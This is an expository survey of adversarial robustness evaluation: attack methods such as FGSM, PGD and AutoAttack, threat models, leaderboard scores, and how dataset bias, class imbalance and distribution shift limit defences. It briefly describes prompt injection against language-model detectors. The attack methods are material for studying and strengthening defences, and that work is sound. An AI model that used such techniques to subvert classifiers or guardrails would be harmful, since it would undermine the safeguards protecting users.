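# Dataset Bias, Rare Cases and the Reliability of Adversarial Defences Across Domains

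## Adversarial defences and the data they are measured on

An adversarial defence is a technique for keeping a machine-learning model accurate when someone deliberately manipulates its inputs. Most of these models are classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to assign an input to a category, such as "stop sign" for a photograph or "malicious" for a message. Researchers train a classifier on one part of a dataset, attack the examples in the remaining part, the test set, and measure the percentage that the model still classifies correctly. Papers and leaderboards report this as the strength of the defence. This percentage depends on the attack, on how far the attacker may alter an input, and on which examples the test set contains.

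### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, within stated limits, so that a model gets it wrong. The best-known one is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, and moved each pixel value up or down by 0.007 on the network's numerical scale, which is about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. People cannot see the change. The network labelled the altered picture a gibbon, as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) notes. The direction of each move came from a formula called the fast gradient sign method:

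$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel would raise the loss, and the attack changes every pixel in that direction by the same small amount ε. These small changes are enough because their effects add up. If a linear model has n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by ε can change the output by εmn, and for a photograph n is easily more than a hundred thousand.

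Prompts, the instructions given to language models, have the same weakness. In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) altered the instruction but not the question it applied to. They introduced typos, swapped words for synonyms, appended irrelevant text, and used English translations of instructions written in six other languages. At least 85% of the people they asked found the altered prompts acceptable, yet two synonym-swapping methods cut performance by 31% and 33% on average over 13 datasets. The models date from 2023 and the figures are out of date, but the method still illustrates a difficulty peculiar to text. Changing one letter can turn "now" into "not", so limiting the number of edits does not guarantee that the meaning survives.

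### Threat models and the limit epsilon

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what they may change, and by how much. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US standards institute NIST, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. A white-box attacker knows the model completely and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Usage varies for cases in between. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues) calls an attack grey-box if the attacker can read the model's output scores, while many image researchers call that black-box too.

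For images, the size of a change is usually measured as a distance. *A.I. Robustness*, by Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, lists the common ones: L0 counts the altered pixels, L2 is ordinary Euclidean distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. Researchers limit the distance to a value ε, small enough that the true label should stay the same. For small images with pixel values from 0 to 1, the customary L∞ limit is 8/255, or eight brightness levels out of 255.

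A robustness score cannot be interpreted without ε, the limit on how much an attack may change the input. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives results for one network design and one training method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy under attack was 46.95% at an ε of 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, which is close to the 10% expected from guessing.

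### Three ways to defend a model

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked versions of its own training examples. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it early, on handwritten digits. Their network's error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though they tested it with the same one-step attack they had trained it on. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the idea its standard form:

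$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the alteration δ, within the allowed set Δ, that does the most damage on a given example. In the outer minimum, the defender chooses parameters that keep this damage low on average over D, the distribution from which the examples are drawn. If the damage were zero for every example, no allowed attack could succeed. Training never achieves this, and instead reaches a compromise that weights each kind of input by its frequency in D.

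A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no alteration within ε can change the model's answer for a particular input. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, judged certified methods not yet competitive with adversarial training on data like CIFAR-10 when ε is large. The proof covers only the inputs on which someone has run it, so a result such as "90% certified" applies only to the test set used.

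Detectors classify each input to a model as malicious or benign, without changing the model itself. Detectors for language models are also called guardrails, and they are often used against prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the model his own instructions, either by typing them in directly or by hiding them in a document the model will later read. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) evaluates two publicly released examples, Meta's Prompt-Guard family and a classifier from ProtectAI. A detector can miss an attack or block a harmless message, and its designers have to trade one error against the other.

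### What a robustness score measures

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model f gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right after an attack. For n test examples, with the bracket equal to 1 when its content is true and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{clean}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i)=y_i\big] \qquad\quad \text{robust}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

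Robust accuracy takes the worst case over alterations to each example (the minimum), so one successful δ is enough to make the example a failure. It then averages over the test examples (the sum), which people tend to forget. If a test set of 10,000 photographs contains 20 of some rare sign, and an attacker can defeat the model on all 20, the score drops by at most 0.2 percentage points.

Nobody can compute the minimum exactly for a large network, so evaluators run an attack and count the examples the network still classifies correctly. They usually use projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves the result back inside the ε limit if necessary, and repeats, often from several random starting points. The one-step method that fooled GoogLeNet is much cruder; *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that its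 inventors designed it to be fast rather than optimal. When an attack misses an adversarial example that exists, the evaluator wrongly counts a success for the defence. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and weaker attacks give higher bounds.

PGD can also fail, for instance when the step size is badly chosen or when inflated output values wipe out the gradient. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove the hand-tuning. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions, a third attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and a fourth, Square Attack, that searches at random without gradients. An example counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. Croce and Hein re-tested 49 models from published papers and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one, with a drop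 of more than 10 points for 13 of them. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from a reported 31.4% to zero. One of the two PGD versions alone had left that model's accuracy at 89.48%, so an evaluator who used only that attack would have concluded that the defence worked. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model lost three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

The same caution applies to adversarial prompts. Zhu and colleagues found that these prompts lowered performance by 18% on average for ChatGPT and by 8% for GPT-4. But they reused the prompts that had worked on ChatGPT because optimising attacks against GPT-4 was too expensive, so it is unclear how much of the difference reflects greater robustness.

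In rare cases, a certificate proves a lower bound on robust accuracy that is close to the upper bound found by an attack. The most robust model that Croce and Hein tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, had a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%. The true value for that test set and that ε lies between the two.

Most published scores for image defences now come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on every entry. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set the perturbation limits at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and its hundred-class version, CIFAR-100, and at 4/255 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They exclude defences that only make gradients useless, such as randomised ones. Where AutoAttack looks unreliable, they ask for adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the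 particular defence. For example, one model's reported score of 52.4% fell to 18.5% under AutoAttack, and to 7.4% when they ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models on the main CIFAR-10 list, 38 on CIFAR-100 and 30 on ImageNet.

Standardisation has done a lot to improve the attacks used in evaluation, but each main ranking still relies on a single test distribution. Croce and colleagues tested the leaderboard's models on variants of CIFAR-10 and found that those with higher robust accuracy on the original tended to have higher robust accuracy on the variants. This result concerns the order of the models and does not establish how many points each one loses. Croce and colleagues also warn in the same paper that a good score does not guarantee safety in a real deployment.

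### Five problems with the data

Attackers have got classifiers to read stop signs as speed-limit signs, a case that Vassilev and colleagues cite. Suppose an engineer trains a traffic-sign classifier on photographs from one country, where signs warning of falling rocks are rare. She adds adversarial training, gets a good score on held-out photographs, and sells the system in a second country.

Dataset bias is a systematic difference between the examples collected and the inputs met in use. Perhaps the photographers worked only in towns, and nearly every stop sign in the collection stands in front of a shop. Within the dataset a shopfront then predicts the label "stop", and the model may come to rely on it. A feature of this sort, predictive in one dataset and without any lasting connection to the label, is a shortcut. Li and colleagues describe it formally by splitting an input into general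 features g and biased features b:

$$P_0(X)=\sum_y P_0(g\mid y)\,P_0(b\mid y)\,P_0(y)$$

Both g and b carry information about the label y under the dataset's distribution P₀, but only g does under the true distribution. The held-out photographs show the same shops, so the test score does not reveal the problem. Li and colleagues observe that gradient-guided attacks tend to alter the biased features. The problem is easy to find outside this example. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) pools 18 datasets for testing prompt detectors, and 11 of them are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so any feature peculiar to a message's source also carries information about its label.

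Class imbalance is a large difference in the number of examples per class. For instance, the engineer may have 10,000 examples of speed-limit signs, which are in the head of the distribution, and only 40 of falling-rocks signs, which are in its tail.

The long tail is a broader idea because it covers kinds of input from any class, such as road signs that are bent, faded, covered in snow, behind a branch or against a low sun. Each kind is rare, but together they make up a substantial share of what a car encounters.

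Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. The inputs can shift, as when a model trained on one country's white warning signs is used in a country where they are yellow. The frequency of each label can also shift, since a mountainous country has more falling-rocks signs. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) gives the example of a model trained on signs photographed where it rarely snows and then used in heavy snow. A snow-covered sign is a tail case in the first place but ordinary where winter lasts for months, so moving the model between them shifts the distribution.

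The fifth problem is long-tail uncertainty, which means the engineer doesn't know how often a defence fails on inputs too rare to be well sampled. If her test set contains twelve falling-rocks signs, a defence that fails on one such sign in ten would still protect all twelve more than a quarter of the time. Ben Braiek and Khomh call this general type of uncertainty epistemic because more data would reduce it, whereas more data would not reduce the noise in the inputs themselves.

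These troubles often arrive together, but each can occur alone.

| Problem | A case in which it occurs alone |
|---|---|
| Dataset bias | The classes are equal in size, viewing conditions hardly vary, and the car stays at home. The photographers, however, caught stop signs only in front of shops. |
| Class imbalance | A faithful sample of uniform roads has a million speed-limit signs and 5,000 falling-rocks signs. The model neglects the smaller class, and 5,000 examples are plenty to measure by how much. |
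| Long tail | The sample is faithful and the classes are equal. The tester also has thousands of pictures of each rare condition, so she knows that the model fails in snow, glare and fog. |
| Distribution shift | The home data are faithful, balanced and amply tested. The second country uses yellow signs. |
| Long-tail uncertainty | Roads are uniform and classes equal, apart from one odd variant of the stop sign that appears twice in the test set. A single scarce variant is no long tail, yet nobody knows the failure rate on it. |

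The distinction between dataset bias and distribution shift is the least clear of these. Both appear as a difference between two distributions, and Li and colleagues treat both as shifts, but their causes and remedies differ. Bias comes from how the data were collected, so it is present from the first day of use, even in the setting the data came from. Shift can arise even with a flawless dataset when the place or time of use changes.

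### A change in the inputs and a change in the attack

Li and colleagues also count adversarial examples as a distribution shift, consisting of altered inputs around the original ones. This view is useful for comparing fields of research, but it obscures a difference that matters for evaluation. Snow falls on signs regardless of the classifier in use, whereas an attacker picks an alteration because a particular classifier gets it wrong, and picks another once the defender has retrained.

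In the formula for robust accuracy, a change in the data and a change in the attack affect different terms. Testing on data from a new country changes the examples x and y, while replacing pixel noise with stickers, or raising ε from 8/255 to 16/255, changes the allowed set Δ. Swapping PGD for AutoAttack changes neither, only how close the measurement comes to the true robust accuracy. Prompt detectors face the same two kinds of change, and might cope with one but fail on the other. The datasets used in *Confidently Wrong* separate the two well. NotInject changes the benign inputs and includes no attacks, since it consists of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. BIPIA changes the attack by moving the malicious instruction from the user's message into a document.

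A published score holds for one set of examples, one perturbation set Δ and one attack procedure. Authors usually state Δ, and stronger attacks have made the attack procedure fairly trustworthy for images. The remaining question is what we can conclude about a defence's robustness on one dataset from its robust accuracy on another.

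## How the data distribution limits attainable robustness

Datasets that are about equally easy to classify can differ greatly in how hard they are to defend. In 2019, the best classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10 differed by less than three percentage points in clean accuracy. But adversarial training reached 89.3% robust accuracy on MNIST at an ε of 0.3, and only 45.8% on CIFAR-10 at the much smaller ε of 8/255. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) asked whether the input distribution alone could produce such a gap, even when the task stays equally difficult.

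### One task, two boundaries

The Bayes classifier has the lowest possible clean error on a given distribution. Passing every input through an invertible map T, which never sends two inputs to the same point, leaves this minimum unchanged, because a classifier can undo T and then apply the original Bayes classifier. The lowest possible robust error (100% minus robust accuracy) may change, however, because the attacker alters the transformed inputs, still by at most ε, and T may have moved them closer to the boundary between the classes.

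In Ding and colleagues' example, an input consists of d random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1, and its label is 1 if the first number exceeds 1/2. The Bayes classifier uses only the first number and makes no errors. Changing the other numbers doesn't affect its output, so an attacker who can change every number by up to ε succeeds only when the first is within ε of 1/2. The robust error is therefore 2ε.

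Now let the label be 1 if the sum of all d numbers exceeds d/2. The Bayes classifier is still perfect on clean inputs, but the attacker can push every number in the same direction and shift the sum by dε. The sum itself rarely strays that far from d/2, because high and low numbers mostly cancel. Ding and colleagues prove that

$$\text{robust error} \;\ge\; 1-\frac{1}{4d\varepsilon^2}$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so d is 3,072. At an ε of 8/255, the robust error is about 6% for the boundary on one coordinate and at least 92% for the boundary on the sum. The second figure is too low because the proof uses a variance of 1/4 for each coordinate. A uniform coordinate has a variance of 1/12, which raises the bound to 97%. Even that bound is loose. The sum has a mean of 1,536 and a standard deviation of 16, and the attacker can shift it by 96, or six standard deviations,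 which is enough to push practically every input across the boundary.

The comparison assumes that T preserves the uniform distribution. Ding and colleagues state uniformity in the formal proposition behind the bound, but in the example they say only that the map is easy to construct. Suitable maps exist because both boundaries divide the cube's volume in half. Invertibility alone would not give the result, because an invertible map could also squeeze each class into its own corner, far from the other, which would make the robust error zero.

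The 92% applies to the classifier with the best clean accuracy, which need not be the best classifier under attack. A classifier that ignores its input and always answers 1 has a robust error of 50% here. The example therefore shows that perfect clean accuracy can rule out robustness, but not how low the robust error could go if the defender gave up some clean accuracy. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) addresses this question with a game between a learner, who may choose any classifier, and an adversary, who is penalised for moving the data. The value of the game is a lower bound on the robust error of every classifier on that distribution, and the paper derives bounds on this value that take less computation.

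The contrast between 6% and 92% also depends on using the L∞ distance. An L∞ attacker can change all 3,072 numbers by the full ε, which moves the input an L2 distance of 1.74 directly towards the boundary on the sum. If 8/255 limited the L2 distance instead, the two robust errors would be about 6% and 9%. With an L2 limit of 0.5, they would be 100% and 92%, making the boundary on the sum safer. How hard a distribution is to defend therefore depends on the threat model.

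### Altering the images and retraining

The boundary is not known for real images, so Ding and colleagues altered two datasets while keeping the pictures recognisable. They smoothed MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, to give it more greys. They saturated CIFAR-10, pushing its pixel values towards 0 and 1. For every variant, they trained new models and tested them on images altered in the same way.

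| Variant | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rounded to black and white | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, most smoothed | 99.0% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, values pulled towards mid-grey | 93.8% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation level 16 | 92.9% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, fully saturated | 80.3% | 79.7% |

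The perturbation limit was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. As saturation increased to level 16, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about two percentage points while robust accuracy rose by 36. Clean accuracy also drops at full saturation, which destroys information.

Saturation moves pixel values near mid-grey apart and values near white closer together. At level 16, values of 0.49 and 0.51 become 0.19 and 0.81. An attacker limited to changes of 8/255 (0.031) per pixel could turn one into the other in the original image but not after saturation. Values of 0.9 and 1.0, however, end up only 0.014 apart, so the attacker can now erase a difference that was safe before. This suggests that the main information left after an attack is whether a pixel was lighter or darker than mid-grey. That may be why the robust accuracy at level 16 almost equals the 80.3% that ordinary training reaches on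 pure black-and-white values.

The gamma experiment matters more in practice, because nobody is likely to deploy a classifier on fully saturated photographs. Gamma correction raises each pixel value to a power and is a common way to adjust exposure. With powers from 0.6 to 1.4, the clean accuracy of ordinary models hardly changed, but both the clean and robust accuracy of adversarially trained models varied widely. A method with 43% robust accuracy on a leaderboard therefore may not reach 43% on pictures from a differently adjusted camera, even after retraining.

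A dataset that is harder to classify can be easier to defend. Fashion-MNIST replaces MNIST's digits with small pictures of clothing, and a variant keeps only the outlines. Ordinary training reached 92.7% accuracy on the full pictures and 88.3% on the outlines, but after adversarial training, robust accuracy was 65.3% on the full pictures and 86.6% on the outlines.

These numbers are from 2019 and from PGD alone, with only ten steps on CIFAR-10, so a stronger attack might lower them. In one case, Ding and colleagues used a certified training method to prove bounds on the robust error. On black-and-white MNIST, the bound was 3.00%, with 97.65% clean accuracy. On the original MNIST, the same method could guarantee only a bound of 37.70%. The method probably accounts for part of that difference, because the certified error also includes inputs for which the proof fails. PGD broke only 4.9% of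 the original digits, though on a different network.

It remains unclear why the pixel distribution matters so much. Saturated pixels sit at the edge of the permitted range, which shrinks the volume of alterations available to the attacker by a factor of about 2 to the power of 2,990. But when Ding and colleagues let the attack leave the permitted range, robust accuracy on fully saturated CIFAR-10 only fell from 79.7% to 79.4%. Saturation also moves the classes further apart, and distance between classes correlates with robustness. To test this explanation, Ding and colleagues shrank the original and the black-and-white MNIST until the distance between classes matched that of a smoothed version. Robust accuracy still differed, at 91.3% for the smoothed digits, 94.6% for the original and 98.6% for the black-and-white ones. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli,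 Aczel and colleagues, 2025) lists the sensitivity to the data distribution as a critical finding, but cites it without repeating the experiment.

### Limits that apply to every classifier

Several theorems go further than the boundary on the sum and claim that no classifier at all can be both accurate and robust on certain data. They rest on the concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional spaces: if a set contains at least half of the probability, nearly all the rest lies a short distance away. For the uniform distribution on a unit cube, the probability of lying within an L2 distance ε of such a set A is

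$$P(A_\varepsilon)\;\ge\;1-e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}$$

The dimension does not appear in the bound, but it affects how visible the change is. An L2 distance of 0.5 spread evenly over 3,072 values changes each one by only about two brightness levels out of 255.

Ding and colleagues apply a sharper version of this inequality to ten classes of equal size, each filling a tenth of the cube. For any one class, the other nine, expanded by 0.5 in every direction, cover at least 99.4% of the cube. At most 0.6% of the cube, or about 6% of the class, is therefore out of an attacker's reach. Even if a classifier has perfect clean accuracy, an attacker can defeat it on at least 94% of inputs. This limit applies to every training method, because the argument does not depend on how the classifier is trained.

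This argument requires the data to fill the cube evenly, but photographs don't, since a random point in the cube looks like static. A theorem by Shafahi and colleagues relaxes the requirement by allowing any distribution whose density for a class stays below some ceiling U, and it multiplies the share of safe inputs by U. If a class occupies a tiny part of the cube, its density there must be enormous, so the lower bound on the share of vulnerable inputs drops below zero and no longer rules anything out.

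In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved that a classifier can be robust at a distance ε only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in a region whose volume is at most of order $e^{-n\varepsilon}$, where n is the number of input values. This is because an input is safe only if it lies at least ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class, and trimming a layer of thickness ε from a high-dimensional region removes almost all its volume. If the classes also occupy well-separated regions, a robust classifier exists, but the result gives no general method for finding it. Pal and colleagues note that their result does not contradict the impossibility theorems, which assume data that are spread out.

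Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested which side of this divide real images are on. They fitted a box around the images of each class in collections of vegetable seed photographs, food photographs and AI-generated pictures, and found that the box's volume shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixels grew. When they put these volumes into Shafahi and colleagues' bound, the result was far below zero for any realistic attack. The measurement is rough because one collection had only 300 photographs per class and another only 500. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore expanded every class to at least 30,000 images with flips, crops and similar changes, and the volumes partly reflect that procedure. Still, the bound is so far below zero that the theorem cannot explain why image classifiers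 are fragile.

Networks trained on these images could still be fooled. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also trained 192 networks on the same pictures at four resolutions and attacked them. They measured the mean squared change per value needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of images. Between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels, it fell about sixfold for the food photographs and more than twentyfold for the AI-generated ones. The total L2 distance for the food photographs rose from about 2.0 to 5.2 because the larger image has 39 times as many values, but it would have risen to about 12 if the change needed per value had stayed the same. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in the geometry of the data or in the design of the networks.

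### How many examples robustness needs

The limits described so far would apply even to a learner that knew the distribution perfectly. Real learners have only a finite sample, and Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) showed in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that a sample large enough for clean accuracy can be far too small for robustness.

Their main model has two classes, each a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions:

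$$y\in\{-1,+1\}\ \text{at random},\qquad x\sim\mathcal N(y\,\theta,\ \sigma^2 I)$$

The two classes are centred at the vectors θ and −θ. The length of θ is about √d, so a typical coordinate has size about 1, while the noise σ in each coordinate may be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$. Any single coordinate is nearly useless for telling the classes apart, but there are so many that one labelled example is enough to learn a linear classifier with a clean error of at most 1%.

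Schmidt and colleagues prove that a linear classifier needs on the order of ε²√d examples to achieve a robust error of at most 1% under an L∞ attack, as long as ε is neither tiny nor above 1/4. They also prove that any learning algorithm given fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples has an expected robust error close to 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. For a fixed ε, robustness therefore requires more examples by a factor of order √d, up to the logarithm. With 3,072 dimensions, √d is about 55 and log d about 8, but the theorems don't specify the constants, so these values can't be read as numbers of photographs.

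The proof shows why robust learning needs the extra examples. After n examples, the learner's best estimate of θ has coordinates of typical size √(n/√d), and the largest of the d coordinates exceeds that by a factor of order √(log d). If the largest is below ε, the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from every input of one class and add it to every input of the other, which makes the two classes indistinguishable given the sample. More examples make the estimate larger, until its largest coordinate exceeds ε and the attacker can no longer subtract or add all of it. The attack requires no access to the model, and one alteration per class works against every learning algorithm.

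A small change in the data distribution can remove the need for extra training examples. In the second model of Schmidt and colleagues, the Bernoulli model, every coordinate is −1 or +1 and agrees with its class pattern slightly more often than not. One example is again enough to learn to classify clean inputs, and linear classifiers again need many more to be robust. But a nonlinear classifier can first round each coordinate to the nearer of −1 and +1. An attacker with an ε below 1 cannot change any sign, so rounding restores the original input and one example is enough for robustness too.

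The Bernoulli model is a simplified but reasonable approximation of MNIST. When Schmidt and colleagues built a fixed thresholding layer into their MNIST network, it became robust with significantly fewer training images, but the same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. This agrees with the experiments on smoothed and saturated images, and is a good reason to distrust a defence supported only by results on MNIST.

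Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, put the shortage of examples and the geometry of the boundary into one formula. They compare a classifier's error under attack with the lowest possible clean error, and show that the difference lies between half of and the whole of a simple sum: the classifier's excess clean error plus the probability that an allowed change can switch its answer. In the example with the two boundaries, the excess clean error is zero both times and all the damage comes from the switching. For the best learning method on the worst distribution in a broad class, the difference is of the order

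$$n^{-\frac{\bar\beta(1+\alpha)}{2\bar\beta+d}}\;+\;\psi(r)$$

Here n is the number of examples, r is the L2 limit on the attack, β̄ is an average of how smoothly the probability of a label varies with the input, and α measures how rare ambiguous inputs are. The left-hand term goes to zero as n grows. The term ψ(r) does not depend on n, so it remains even when the learner knows the distribution exactly. It depends on the direction in which the label probability is least smooth, so extra smoothness in other directions does not improve its order.

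Zhang and colleagues assume that the data cover the whole cube with a density bounded above and below, which is again untrue of photographs. Their rate is also of little use for describing photographs. With α and β̄ equal to 1 and 3,072 dimensions, doubling the training set would shrink the left-hand term by less than 0.1%. Such simplifying assumptions about the data are typical of this literature. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 77 papers on how data affect robustness and found that most of the formal results rest on uniform, Gaussian or Bernoulli models.

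Experiments are needed to determine how much of the shortfall in robustness on CIFAR-10 comes from too few examples and how much would remain with unlimited data. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that withstood attack on nearly all its training images but on only 47% of test images, which they took as a sign that the dataset may be too small. The training result shows that those particular images can be defended, but not whether new ones can be. Ding and colleagues varied the size of the training set and found different results across datasets. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still rising when all the available images had been used, but on the MNIST variants it levelled off at 27,000 images and remained lower for the smoothed digits than for the originals.

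## Class imbalance: why rare classes are protected least

Adversarial training weights each class by its frequency, so a defender with 10,000 speed-limit signs and 40 falling-rocks signs can improve average robustness by leaving some of the falling-rocks signs unprotected. This happens even when the data distribution is known exactly, so a shortage of examples is not the only reason rare classes are less robust.

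### Two overlapping classes

Suppose that each input is a single number. Inputs of the common class follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, inputs of the rare class one with mean +1 and variance 1, and the common class is five times as frequent. The classifier picks a threshold t and answers "rare" for anything above it. Clean accuracy is highest where the two densities, weighted by frequency, are equal:

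$$5\,e^{-(t+1)^2/2}=e^{-(t-1)^2/2}\quad\Rightarrow\quad t=\frac{\ln 5}{2}\approx 0.80$$

An attacker who can move every input by up to ε = 0.5 pushes common inputs to the right and rare ones to the left, so the two classes are now centred at −0.5 and +0.5. The same condition with these means gives t = ln 5, or about 1.61. The threshold moves because the effect of the five-to-one ratio is inversely proportional to the distance between the class means, and the attack halves that distance.

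| Threshold | Robust accuracy, common class | Robust accuracy, rare class | Robust accuracy, overall | Clean accuracy, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (halfway between the classes) | 69.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.80 (best clean accuracy) | 90.4% | 38.0% | 81.7% | 90.0% |
| 1.61 (best robust accuracy) | 98.3% | 13.4% | 84.1% | 87.5% |
| None (always answer "common") | 100% | 0% | 83.3% | 83.3% |

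Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 1.61 increases overall robust accuracy by 2.4 points but reduces the rare class's protection by nearly two-thirds. At the most robust threshold, overall robust accuracy is less than one point higher than that of a classifier that never recognises the rare class.

The overall figures apply only if attacks have the same five-to-one class ratio as the inputs. But *Taming the Long Tail* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers can deliberately target rare classes. Against an attacker who targets only falling-rocks signs, the defence works 13.4% of the time.

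Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, prove a general version. Their inputs have n independent coordinates with means of ±η, and the common class is r times as frequent. The rare class's error under attack is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt n(\eta-\varepsilon)+\frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt n\,\eta}\right)\ \text{(best clean classifier)},\qquad \Phi\!\left(-\sqrt n(\eta-\varepsilon)+\frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt n\,(\eta-\varepsilon)}\right)\ \text{(best robust classifier)}$$

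where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With n = 1, η = 1, ε = 0.5 and r = 5, the errors are 62.0% and 86.6%, which agrees with the table. The two expressions differ only in the last denominator, so the robust classifier is always worse for the rare class when r exceeds 1. How much worse depends on how far the classes overlap. With 25 such coordinates instead of one, the rare class's error would rise only from 1.0% to 1.5%.

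The theorem is about where to put the boundary, since both of its classifiers weight every coordinate equally. In a real network, adversarial training also changes which features the network relies on, which provides most of its benefit. Cho and colleagues did find that on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, an ordinary network protected the rarest class better than an adversarially trained one, but they used a weak attack with an ε of 2/255. At the usual 8/255, an ordinary network has a robust accuracy of zero, so adversarial training can't do worse.

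### Long-tailed CIFAR-10

The standard test bed for this problem is long-tailed CIFAR-10. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021) used it in *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*, which they describe as the first study of the subject. The dataset keeps all 5,000 training images of the first class and makes each following class smaller than the one before by a constant factor. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest. At a ratio of 50, the classes have roughly 5,000, 3,240, 2,100, 1,360, 880, 570, 370, 240, 150 and 100 images, about 14,000 in total instead of 50,000.

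The test set stays balanced, so every "overall" figure below counts all classes equally. This is partly why rebalancing a defence improves its published score. In the two-class example, moving the threshold from 1.61 back to 0 raises overall robust accuracy from 55.8% to 69.1% on a balanced test set, but lowers it from 84.1% to 69.1% if the test inputs keep the five-to-one ratio.

After adversarial training on the long-tailed set, both clean and robust accuracy fell from the head classes to the tail classes, and the loss of clean accuracy that usually comes with adversarial training was largest in the tail. To separate the effect of imbalance from that of scarcity, Wu and colleagues also trained on a balanced set with the same total number of images. Accuracy in every class was lower than with the full dataset. Training on the long-tailed set made the head classes more robust than training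 on balanced data did, as happens to the common class in the two-class example.

Wu and colleagues split robust accuracy into two parts:

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\text{clean accuracy}-\text{boundary error}$$

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but are close enough to a decision boundary for an attack to succeed. It can fall simply because the model classifies fewer inputs correctly, so a low boundary error doesn't by itself show that a class is well protected. In the example, moving the threshold from 0.80 to 1.61 lowers the rare class's boundary error from about 20 points to 14 for this reason.

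Wu and colleagues combined adversarial training with many existing methods for improving clean accuracy on imbalanced data. The table gives a selection of their results for a large network (WideResNet-34-10), an imbalance ratio of 50 and an ε of 8/255. All figures are percentages, and the boundary error is measured with AutoAttack.

| Method added to adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Robust, 20-step PGD | Robust, AutoAttack | Boundary error |
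|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.33 | 29.30 | 28.15 | 34.18 |
| Sample rare classes more often | 58.62 | 25.06 | 24.25 | 34.37 |
| Weight rare classes more in the loss | 64.33 | 34.53 | 29.01 | 35.32 |
| Adjust outputs for class size during training | 74.46 | 32.45 | 30.55 | 43.91 |
| Adjust outputs for class size afterwards | 74.25 | 31.95 | 30.45 | 43.80 |
| Cosine classifier | 56.59 | 29.38 | 27.23 | 29.36 |
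| Rescale the classifier's weights by class size | 73.84 | 39.05 | 28.23 | 45.61 |

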